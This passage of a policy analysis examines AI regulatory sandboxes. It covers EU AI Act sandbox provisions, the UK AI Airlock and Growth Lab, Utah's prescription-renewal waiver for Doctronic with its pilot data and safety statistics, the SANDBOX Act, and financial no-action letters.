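| The conformity assessment before sale | No, but assessors must take the exit report into account |

Suppose Tarn's plan lets recruiters see the rankings, and 40 older applicants miss out on interviews because of a flaw in the software. If Tarn followed the plan and the authority's guidance, it pays no fine under the AI Act, but the applicants can still sue. An equality body can also fine Tarn if national law allows it, unless that body helped to supervise the test.

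Ahern thinks the remaining liability may deter firms, and suggests requiring participating firms to carry insurance that would compensate anyone the test harms. That seems better than shielding firms from claims, because the people harmed did not design the test and get nothing from it.

The relief from fines currently has limited practical value. The high-risk duties for hiring software do not begin until December 2027, so a firm that tests such software today has few duties to breach. Supervised real-world testing also does not count as placing a product on the market or putting it into service. Ahern concludes that the rest of the Act probably still applies inside a sandbox, since participants would otherwise not need protection from fines.

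Article 57(12) makes both "providers and prospective providers" liable for damage, but the condition for avoiding fines mentions only prospective providers, so firms with products already on the market may not be protected. The Commission's draft would have admitted such products if their makers planned to modify them substantially. A court would probably protect these firms from fines too, but a cautious lawyer would want the authority to confirm it in writing.

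Article 59 comes closest to a waiver. It lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop certain systems in the public interest, if they meet a list of conditions. Ahern reports a belief that these conditions may be too burdensome to attract many firms. Anyone who doesn't qualify needs a legal basis under ordinary data protection law. The EDPS asked the Commission to state this rule in a recital. The final recitals omit it, but it still applies.

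Most participants therefore get supervised compliance, and the main benefit is learning how an authority interprets the law before they have to obey it.

### Where officials have discretion

Article 57(11) preserves the authorities' powers to supervise and correct. But where the law gives them discretion, they must use it "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union". Ahern gives the example of a law that allows proportionate treatment of small firms, which an authority could apply more generously to a sandbox participant.

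The protection from fines makes this discretion more powerful, because generous advice can have much the same effect as waiving the fine. Suppose the authority advises Tarn that 500 applicants to one employer are enough to test the software for age bias, when a proper test would need several employers. If Tarn follows that advice in good faith and falls short of the Act's requirements, the authorities cannot fine it for that failure.

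A formal waiver specifies which rule is waived and for how long, whereas advice to one firm may never become public, so other firms cannot tell whether they would get the same advice. An authority must stay within the law when it gives advice, and a court can disagree with its interpretation. The Act protects firms "participating" in a sandbox, so a firm that leaves and keeps relying on the same advice may lose that protection.

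### How many sandboxes are open

Every member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox or join one. In June 2025, Ahern found that only Spain had one running. Five countries were actively preparing, four had announced their intentions and 16 had published no detailed plans (the count leaves out Greece). Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, still relied on these figures in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus then moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Some countries may have opened sandboxes since Ahern's count. Finland, for example, expected to have its rules in force by February 2026.

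Spain received 44 applications for its AI sandbox in a call that closed in January 2025, and chose 12 projects. Innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's score. Testing began that April. The projects included tools for assessing credit risk, checking job applicants against a vacancy, verifying people's ages, transcribing emergency calls, and monitoring patients by telephone. Officials wanted a variety of high-risk systems so that they would learn about several sectors at once.

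The Spanish supervisor drew on its sandbox to write compliance guidelines, which it published in December 2025. The guidelines may prove more useful than the help it gave the 12 participants, because any firm can read them. But neither Ahern nor Marcelin reports whether the participants' products became safer or reached the market sooner. So far, Spain's sandbox has shown that firms will apply and that an authority can turn their questions into guidance.

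According to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks the legislation, the Commission published a draft of the detailed rules for the sandboxes in December 2025 and adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal the next day, three months after the original deadline for the sandboxes and less than nine months before the new one.

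The final Article 57 also permits, but does not require, the AI Office to set up a sandbox for the whole EU. It gives no start date, although the proposal had the sandbox operating from 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The sandbox would cover the systems that the Office itself supervises, such as those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. Small firms and "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business category, would have priority. Lewis Silkin (2026) welcomes the inclusion of small mid-caps because growing companies previously lost support as soon as they left that category.

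### Choosing the most lenient country

Ahern expects firms to practise "sandbox arbitrage". The Act's requirements are broad, and each national authority must decide what they mean for a particular product, so a country could gain a reputation for leniency.

Article 58 makes this more tempting by requiring member states to recognise participation in each other's sandboxes, with the same legal effects. Tarn could take its software to the most accommodating authority and use the exit report throughout the EU. Mutual recognition is sensible because without it a firm might have to repeat the same test in 27 countries, but it also means that one authority's poor judgement can affect every other member state.

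The safeguard is a common set of rules. In its draft, the Commission asked authorities only to take account of shared templates. Under the recitals of the final regulation, authorities should apply the templates, adjust them only where this is strictly necessary and they can justify it, and use the same selection criteria.

This should make it harder to compete by offering easier entry or less paperwork. It does less to prevent lenient judgement, because two authorities can fill in the same template and still disagree about whether 500 applicants are enough. The European AI Board, where the member states coordinate, could reduce such differences by comparing how authorities treated similar products.

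A lenient authority also has less to offer than it would in a scheme that waived rules. It can protect a firm from fines during the test and write a favourable report, but it cannot license the product. Ahern accepts that some competition between sandboxes may be healthy. A firm may choose a foreign sandbox because its staff are quick and understand the technology, so a popular sandbox is not necessarily lax. Only Spain's sandbox was running when Ahern wrote, so there were no others to compare it with, and the arbitrage argument remains a prediction.

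### Exit reports as a seal of approval

Under the recitals that Europalov reproduces, completing a sandbox does not give a company permission to sell its product. It also creates no "presumption of conformity", the legal assumption that a product meets the requirements unless someone shows otherwise. A customer who sees that Tarn completed a government sandbox may still wrongly assume that the government approved its software.

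Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products, must take exit reports "positively into account" to speed up their work. Ahern quotes a description of Luxembourg's planned sandbox as offering "an assurance of compliance", with the notified bodies providing "the stamp". Many buyers will miss the difference between the assurance and the stamp. Providers of some high-risk systems may carry out the conformity assessment themselves, in which case the exit report could be the only document about the product that the provider did not write.

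Some scholars would give successful participants a presumption of conformity, so that they don't have to prove the same things twice. Ahern warns that without such a reward, firms may decide that a sandbox isn't worth the effort. Once official technical standards are ready, firms will be able to get the same presumption by following them.

The case for a presumption is weak while sandboxes are new and authorities may differ in strictness. A sandbox may examine only one or two of the Act's requirements, and a product can change soon after the test. Each report could better save effort by stating which version the authority tested, against which requirements and on how many people. An assessor could then accept those results and check the rest.

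### Confidential results

Under Article 57(8) of the EU AI Act, a sandbox exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. The Commission and the AI Board also need the firm's consent to see it. A firm whose software turns out to rank older applicants unfairly can therefore keep the report from the EU bodies that are supposed to learn from sandboxes. The published reports will probably be mostly success stories.

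Firms have good reasons to want secrecy. They may have to show algorithms and business plans to officials who also deal with their competitors. Spain promised "permanent confidentiality" for trade secrets to reassure them. Firms may also worry that officials will find faults they would rather discover in private.

The Act has two partial safeguards. An authority that suspends a test must inform the AI Office, and each authority must report every year on its sandbox's results, including incidents and lessons. The authority must publish either these reports or abstracts of them, and a short abstract could leave out almost everything of interest.

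The EDPS found the draft regulation unclear about publishing exit reports. One provision covered publishing them with the firm's agreement, and another covered publishing reports or their key findings. The EDPS asked whether the second applied only when the firm had refused. If it did, authorities could publish the lessons of a failed test without the firm's permission. The draft also required authorities to publish their annual reports, whereas the Act allows them to publish abstracts instead.

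Utah's legal sandbox shows that a regulator can publish useful figures without revealing trade secrets. An AI sandbox could publish how many people took part in each test, how many complained and how many tests the authority stopped. A firm that objects to publishing these figures is a poor candidate for testing AI on the public.

### Supervisors with too few staff

Article 57(4) requires governments to give their sandboxes "sufficient resources" but sets no minimum. Running a sandbox requires people who understand machine learning, product safety, data protection and discrimination law, and can apply all of these to anything from a credit score to an electricity network. Such people are scarce even in Brussels. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 people. That unit does different work, but national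 authorities and the AI Office will seek many of the same specialists.

Fees will not solve the problem, because small firms have priority and normally pay nothing, and sandboxes can charge larger firms no more than the actual cost. Under Article 58, sandboxes are also expected to keep up with demand. If every EU country ran a sandbox the size of Spain's first round, the EU would have 324 places.

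An understaffed authority can turn applicants away, which is frustrating but fairly safe, or supervise participants less closely. Looser supervision is worse because a participant keeps its protection from fines even if officials are too busy to notice that the guidance they gave was wrong.

The final regulation allows authorities to consider their capacity when selecting projects and to concentrate on a few sectors at a time. It also encourages countries to share a sandbox and use existing EU testing facilities. Sharing makes sense for small countries, but in 2025 Ahern found no sign that any planned to do so, and little precedent for sharing in finance. The EDPS also wanted clearer consultation between authorities about risks to fundamental rights. The final recitals partly address this by providing for the authorities that protect those rights to join relevant projects.

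A small authority would do better to admit three firms and watch them closely than to admit 12 and read their reports afterwards.

### The Council Recommendation

The EU is also encouraging sandboxes that do lift rules. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on sandboxes in all fields. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the proposal, which looks like modest administrative coordination, as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". On 4 December the Council announced that the member states' governments had agreed on the Recommendation.

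According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), a sandbox under these principles can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Governments should specify who may take part, who is liable, what stays confidential and how a product reaches the market afterwards. They should also have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. The text encourages cross-border sandboxes and joint guidance on how to evaluate the results.

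The Recommendation is not binding and cannot suspend any part of the AI Act. It will affect AI firms through other laws. A company with a delivery robot, for example, might get advice on the Act in an AI sandbox while a national transport sandbox lifts a rule that every vehicle must have a driver. The authorities running the two sandboxes would need to agree on who can stop the test, because the AI authority would be checking compliance while the transport authority had removed a protection.

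The call for evaluation may matter most in the long run, because governments that agree in advance on what to measure could avoid a dispute like the ongoing one over Britain's financial sandbox.

### The UK's AI Airlock and AI Growth Lab

The UK is outside the AI Act and has tried a sandbox for one sector. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, which also regulates medical devices, opened the AI Airlock in 2024 for AI products that existing device rules fit poorly. That December it named five technologies for the pilot:

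- software from Lenus Health that predicts risks for people with chronic lung disease
- a Philips system that drafts the summary of a radiology report
- a service from Newton's Tree that monitors how AI tools perform in hospitals
- OncoFlow, which helps to plan cancer patients' care
- AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, a language model that answers clinicians' questions from official medical guidelines.

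The products raised different questions for the regulator. A system that writes text can invent a finding, so the MHRA needs to know how a manufacturer should detect and count such errors. A risk score may be accurate without showing a doctor why a patient scored highly. A tool can also get worse after a hospital installs it because the patients or scanners change, and a check before sale cannot detect that.

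Like the EU's sandboxes, the Airlock offers advice and supervised testing, and taking part is not approval. The MHRA chose seven more technologies for a second phase in 2025. Because the Airlock covers so few products, each with its own problem, it is better suited to finding gaps in the rules than to measuring whether sandboxes make devices safer.

In October 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed an AI Growth Lab that would go much further, temporarily switching off or changing individual rules for companies testing AI in fields such as healthcare, transport and professional services. Companies would need a licence, and breaching its terms could end the test and lead to a fine. Some protections, including fundamental rights and workers' rights, could not be switched off or changed. If a test went well, the government could make the rule change permanent.

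The department asked for evidence until early January 2026. The lab was then still a proposal, and the new legislation its broad powers would need had not been passed. The department had left open whether the government or individual regulators would run it. A government-run lab could help products that fall under several regulators, but the officials lifting a rule might know less than the regulators about the danger it was meant to prevent. They would also belong to a government that wants the tests to succeed. Regulators should at least be able to veto the suspension of a safety rule they enforce.

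## Waivers of existing law for AI in the United States

Utah already suspends individual laws for companies that want to test AI, as the British government proposes to do through its AI Growth Lab. A 2024 statute, SB 149, created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and lets it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", temporary waivers that come with a contract. The best-known agreement allows a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. In Congress, Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a scheme to waive federal rules for much longer, with less power for the agencies that enforce them.

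### How Utah grants a waiver

The office accepts applications from any industry. Its director, Zach Boyd, explained in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that applicants have no good way to offer their products under existing law. Either the law is ambiguous, or it forbids the product and the company argues that legislators probably never meant it to.

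An applicant submits a detailed plan for deployment and safety. For health products, the office consults practising specialists, public health experts and regulators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The office then monitors the pilot and reports its findings to the legislature. The office opened in July 2024. Government Technology mentions an earlier agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot. The programme is separate from the legal services sandbox that Utah's Supreme Court runs.

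Doctronic signed its contract in October 2025 and launched the service in January 2026. The signed text, which appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows the company's AI to authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents, a task that state law reserves for licensed professionals. Most of the other relief resembles a no-action letter, in that the state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain rules. The division will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the doctor doesn't deal with the patient directly.

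The AI must follow most of Utah's rules for telehealth providers, but the contract excuses it from keeping medical records and making them available to patients. This waiver is surprising, because a patient who suspects a mistake would want those records. Doctronic promised, though, to log every decision the system makes and keep the logs available for review.

| Who might act against Doctronic | What the contract leaves them |
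|---|---|
| The state licensing division | Nothing, for renewals that follow the contract |
| An injured patient | Every legal remedy that existed before |
| Other state and local agencies | Their usual powers, except where the contract expressly waives a law |
| Federal regulators | All their powers, because a state cannot waive federal law |
| The AI policy office | The power to end the agreement at any time and for any reason |

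Doctronic also has to cover any losses that the office or the division suffers because of the pilot. It can't mention the agreement in its advertising without permission, and the contract states that the waiver is not an endorsement. This is a sensible precaution against customers mistaking a test for official approval, although the launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*, somewhat undermined it.

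### What the AI may renew

The contract lists 192 drugs. Many are routine treatments for long-term conditions, such as atorvastatin for high cholesterol, lisinopril for high blood pressure and metformin for diabetes. The list also includes antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and a few over-the-counter products, such as melatonin. Some are riskier. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, can itself disturb the heart's rhythm.

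The AI may not renew prescriptions for controlled substances, start a new treatment or change an existing one. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) added that the list of drugs it can renew excludes injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

A renewal, for which Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives a price of $4, works as follows:

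1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI checks the name, drug and dose.
3. The AI looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests.
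5. It either approves 30, 60 or 90 more days of the drug or passes the case to a doctor.

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and they need to see one in person or by video after a limited number of renewals.

The contract reduces doctors' review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor still checks every renewal, but after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, doctors check a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals.

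Other accounts of the phases differ. Dinsmore says the first phase covers 250 renewals of each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second. The office can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed since October 2025. The difference matters because a patient in the second phase could receive a renewal that no doctor sees.

### The first five months of data

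In May the state published results from the first phase, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the data sheet. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. The doctor agreed that this was necessary in 69% of them and thought the AI was too cautious in the rest.

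For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) | 72 |
| AI escalated the case | 19 | 9 (thought the AI too cautious) | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The six renewals that doctors would have held back matter most for safety. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually sided with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the share judged appropriate from 91% to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah told its medical board that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

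The 97% is less reassuring than it looks because the second doctor apparently reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts. The second review could therefore raise the AI's score but never lower it. Had the second doctor also checked the 66 approved renewals, he or she would probably have objected to some of them.

Caution is also warranted because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they were unlikely to notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The state has since arranged an independent evaluation.

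Doctronic's application also relied on a study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. The study also tested a different skill from the one renewals require, since urgent care mostly involves new problems, whereas a renewal depends on what has changed since the patient last saw a doctor.

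### What a record without serious harm can rule out

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is more reassuring if the number of patients was large.

Suppose that each renewal has the same small chance p of causing serious harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians treat a value of p as ruled out if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value still in play therefore satisfies

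(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A clean record in 250 cases is therefore compatible with serious harm to as many as 1.2% of patients, or one in 83. The table applies the same calculation, counting one case per patient, to each stage of the Doctronic pilot that has a fixed number of patients and to a newer Utah pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives Nolla's figures.

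| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors | Highest rate that a clean record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, phase one | 250 | Before the renewal | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, phase two | 1,000 | After the renewal | 0.3% |
| Nolla, stage one | 100 | Two doctors, before the prescription | 3% |
| Nolla, stage two | Up to 500 | After the prescription, at least weekly | 0.6% at best |

A rate of 0.3% would mean serious harm to 300 people in a service with 100,000 patients. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 cases without serious harm. These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. Most of the drugs are familiar ones that the patients already take.

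This calculation can make the pilot look safer than it may be. In phase one, a doctor can stop a bad renewal, so a clean record mainly shows that the AI and the doctor are safe together. The AI also recommends renewal for only 72% of requests, so if phase one has 250 requests, only about 180 would test its approvals, and the limit rises to 1.7%. Some harm takes months to appear, and patients may not connect it with the renewal.

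Averaging results across drugs can also obscure the risk from a dangerous one. If 250 patients were spread evenly across the 192 drugs, there would be little more than one patient per drug. Most will be taking common medicines, so phase one could easily finish without any patients on flecainide.

At this scale, near-misses are more informative than injuries. Doctronic scores each disagreement between the AI and a doctor on a published scale of medical risk, and none of those it had reported by April was worse than "minor-to-moderate". A reviewer who found even two or three potentially lethal approvals among 250 would have learned more than by waiting a year for injuries. The independent evaluators should check the risk scores first, because the company assigned them itself.

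### The medical board's request to stop

Utah's Medical Licensing Board advises the state on the regulation of doctors. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that each prescription renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this may stay on a poor treatment for years.

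The state refused the next day. Boyd and the head of the licensing division replied that a doctor was still checking every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They offered to share data with the board and consult it on future pilots, but reminded it that its role was advisory. They also complained that the members had agreed on the letter outside a public meeting. Alan Smith, the board's chair, described the state's attitude to the Associated Press as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press story carried by ABC News, 2026).

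The state's reply is sound for phase one but doesn't address the later phases, which are the ones that worried the board. It also leaves little reason for a waiver in phase one. Telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions for people they have never met, and an AI that prepares the file for a doctor's signature needs much less legal relief than one that renews prescriptions without a doctor's signature. The waiver starts to matter once doctors review renewals after they are issued instead of before, and the state will need the board's confidence at that point.

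Other groups sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that renewals often require individual judgment and are not a low-risk task to automate. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the AI policy office proposed substantial changes to it. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and the office accepted many of them:

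- Flecainide should come off the list.
- Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer should go to a doctor. They should also see a doctor at about 90 days and have recent laboratory results on file.
- The AI should never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor at 60 days and every quarter after that.
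- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

The same memo discussed whether the AI should have to see a patient's full medical record. A pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. The office nevertheless rejected a strict requirement, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask anyone who declined both options for a reason.

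The office's best argument is that ordinary care often falls short of the strict standard too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of refills after barely looking at the files, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed. But the memo concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors at least meet the patient, and that a full record helps most in long-term treatment.

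The office's other argument, that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, is weaker. The memo calls for laboratory results before some refills and mentions metformin, statins and thyroid tests as cases where the record would help. All of these involve drugs still on the list.

On the whole, the board was right about the risk, and the state was probably right that an immediate halt was unnecessary. The state could have avoided most of the quarrel by showing the board the drug list in October 2025. It has since formed a working group with the board and asked the board to help judge about 40 proposals for new pilots. Constantin reported in July 2026 that the board still wanted the pilot halted (*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*).

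Outside researchers reported that attackers may be able to exploit vulnerabilities in the system. The state's AI policy office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and block controlled substances.

### Who pays for a mistake

The contract preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor-patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200.

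The AI policy office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals made under the pilot. In later slides, the state listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements. The state should have caught these terms before launch, because the right to sue does little for a patient whose claim is capped at $200.

It is also unclear whom a patient would sue. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not yet decided whether a company whose AI prescribes has the same responsibility. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, so a patient who wins a claim is more likely to be paid.

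### The federal regulator's silence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that guides treatment, while the states license doctors. Doctronic's executives say their AI falls under state authority. Kirk Cullimore, the Utah senator who sponsored the waiver law, sums up the same view with the slogan "doctor, not device".

Some experts think Doctronic is doing something the FDA regulates. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

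The company is thus relying on two kinds of relief. Utah granted relief through a published contract with conditions and an end date. The FDA has apparently decided not to intervene, with no contract, conditions or end date, and it could reverse that decision at any time. If the system harmed someone, Utah could show what it had required of the company, but the FDA would have no requirements to show.

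In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Eric Bressman (2026), a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". He wants common standards that an AI must meet before it practises, much as doctors must complete training and pass examinations. Utah's officials seem open to the idea. Their slides outline a possible system in which the FDA would assess an AI's training and the state would supervise a "digital residency". Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

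### Scope creep

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, Mello's main warning is that once a system is accepted, its maker may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it faced at the start. TechTarget, which reported her argument, calls this "scope creep".

Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 medicines used for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. His co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it overcautious. That might well help patients, but the approvals counted so far would then have come from a stricter system than the one in use.

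Under the 3/n rule, each clean case adds to n only if the system stays roughly the same. So after a significant change, such as looser approval criteria or a new class of drug, the state should start a new count for the affected decisions and go back to reviewing them before release. The contract doesn't require this. Boyd can approve an amended plan in writing after consulting the licensing division.

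The programme has already moved beyond renewals. Nolla announced in October 2026 that its app is allowed to issue first prescriptions for acne, after an AI examines five photographs of the patient's face. It calls this the first such authorisation in the country. Nolla has its own agreement and its own stages, so this is not scope creep in Mello's sense. To advance, it needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Doctronic's 91% on first review would have fallen short, so Utah may have learned to set firmer tests in advance. But even if none of Nolla's first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be 3%.

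### The pilot in December 2026

In July the company said it expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but in August the pilot was still in its first phase. If the limit of 250 patients still applied, either few people had used the service or the state had chosen to keep doctors in place for longer. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI as AI pilots in the state.

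The contract's 12 months ended on about 24 October. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, but neither side appears to have announced an extension or a move to the second phase by early December. With a full extension, the pilot could run until October 2027.

The benefits are even less certain than the risks. Pavelle links missed medication to 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription, including its cost. A chatbot can remove only some of those difficulties. The AI policy office admitted in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits, since it had left measuring most of them for later phases. It did have anecdotes about patients who liked getting help at night or in their own language.

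Utah deserves credit for openness. Anyone can read the contract, the drug list, the board's complaint and the memo criticising Doctronic's terms, whereas exit reports from EU sandboxes are confidential by default.

### Sandboxes in other states

Arizona, Delaware and Texas have AI sandboxes too, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Associated Press also counts Wyoming among the states waiving rules for AI. The Texas scheme, part of a broader AI law that took effect in January 2026, lets companies test for up to 36 months.

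Companies can therefore choose among states. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox" and was friendly to technology, and the company has since talked to regulators in Arizona. A state that required a full medical record for every renewal would be stricter than Utah, and Doctronic could go elsewhere. Patients have less choice because they usually depend on what their own state allows.

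### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal rules that hinder an AI product. The office would send each request to the agency that enforces the rule. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

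| | Doctronic's contract with Utah | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| Law that officials can waive | State | Federal |
| Longest possible waiver | Two years | Ten years, in two-year terms |
| If the regulator doesn't answer | No waiver, because the licensing division must sign | Approval after 90 days |
| If the regulator refuses | No waiver | The White House can overrule it |
| Reports of harm | Required, with no separate deadline for urgent cases | Within 72 hours |

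Cruz argues that many federal rules predate AI and block useful products for no good reason, and that the United States could lose its lead over China as a result. He says a sandbox is not a free pass, since companies would have to explain the risks and how they would reduce them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports the approach. Supporters expect the tests to show regulators which rules are out of date, and the White House office would report to Congress on rules worth changing.

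The Doctronic example partly supports this argument. An agreement with one company is easy to correct, and Utah proposed new rules for blood thinners and steroids within four months of launch, far faster than most legislatures could have. A federal waiver might also be better than the FDA's current silence, because if Doctronic had to apply for one, the agency could attach conditions and the company would have to report injuries.

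The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued against the bill in September 2026. The provisions most open to objection govern what happens when an agency is slow or unwilling.

Supporters of the 90-day limit are right that without a deadline, an agency can block an application by ignoring it. But automatic approval means that the public bears the risk when an agency has too few staff. It also rewards companies for submitting complicated applications, or many at once. Utah's experts reviewed a list of 192 common drugs before launch and removed several, and the state still had to add restrictions afterwards. A hurried FDA reviewer with a less familiar product could miss much more. A deadline could work without automatic approval if a late agency had to explain the delay publicly and a court could order it to decide.

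The White House override has a similar flaw. The reviewer would be a small policy office that answers to the president and has no drug or aircraft inspectors, and companies with political connections would have an advantage. In Utah, by contrast, the licensing division had to sign the contract, so the people who enforced the rule could have blocked the waiver. Someone should be able to review an agency's refusal, since the agency may be too attached to its own rules, but an independent panel with relevant expertise would be a better reviewer than the White House office.

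Ten years is also too long for an experiment. A developer may replace its model several times in that period, while a rival without a waiver would have to follow the ordinary rule throughout. Supporters can reply that investors need some certainty and that officials can end the waiver at each renewal. However, an agency that has watched a product for four years ought to know whether the rule is bad and, if it is, the rule should be repealed for every company.

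The 72-hour reporting rule is the bill's best feature, and Utah should copy it. The rule works well for harm a company will quickly hear about, such as a crash or an overdose, but does much less for harm nobody notices, such as a patient taking the wrong dose for two years. A waiver should therefore also require regular audits.

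## No-action letters

Most of the relief in Doctronic's contract with Utah was a promise not to enforce certain rules. American financial regulators have long made similar promises in no-action letters. Two of them are close precedents for AI research exemptions. One went to a company that uses AI to approve loans, and the other to a university that worked with a commercial partner to run a betting market for research.

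### How a letter to one firm becomes a general rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission developed the no-action letter. In it, staff promise only that they will not recommend enforcement, so the commissioners can still decide to sue. The letter also doesn't bind courts or stop an injured investor from suing. But it is valuable because an agency seldom brings a case that its own staff oppose.

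A no-action letter from the SEC covers only the facts in the request, but it also influences other companies because the agency publishes both requests and replies, under a rule set out in eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*. Suppose a broker asks whether it may keep customer records in a new format, and staff agree on the condition that it also keeps an index. Other brokers' lawyers will read the letter and advise their clients to keep the same index, and after a few years the whole industry may do so.

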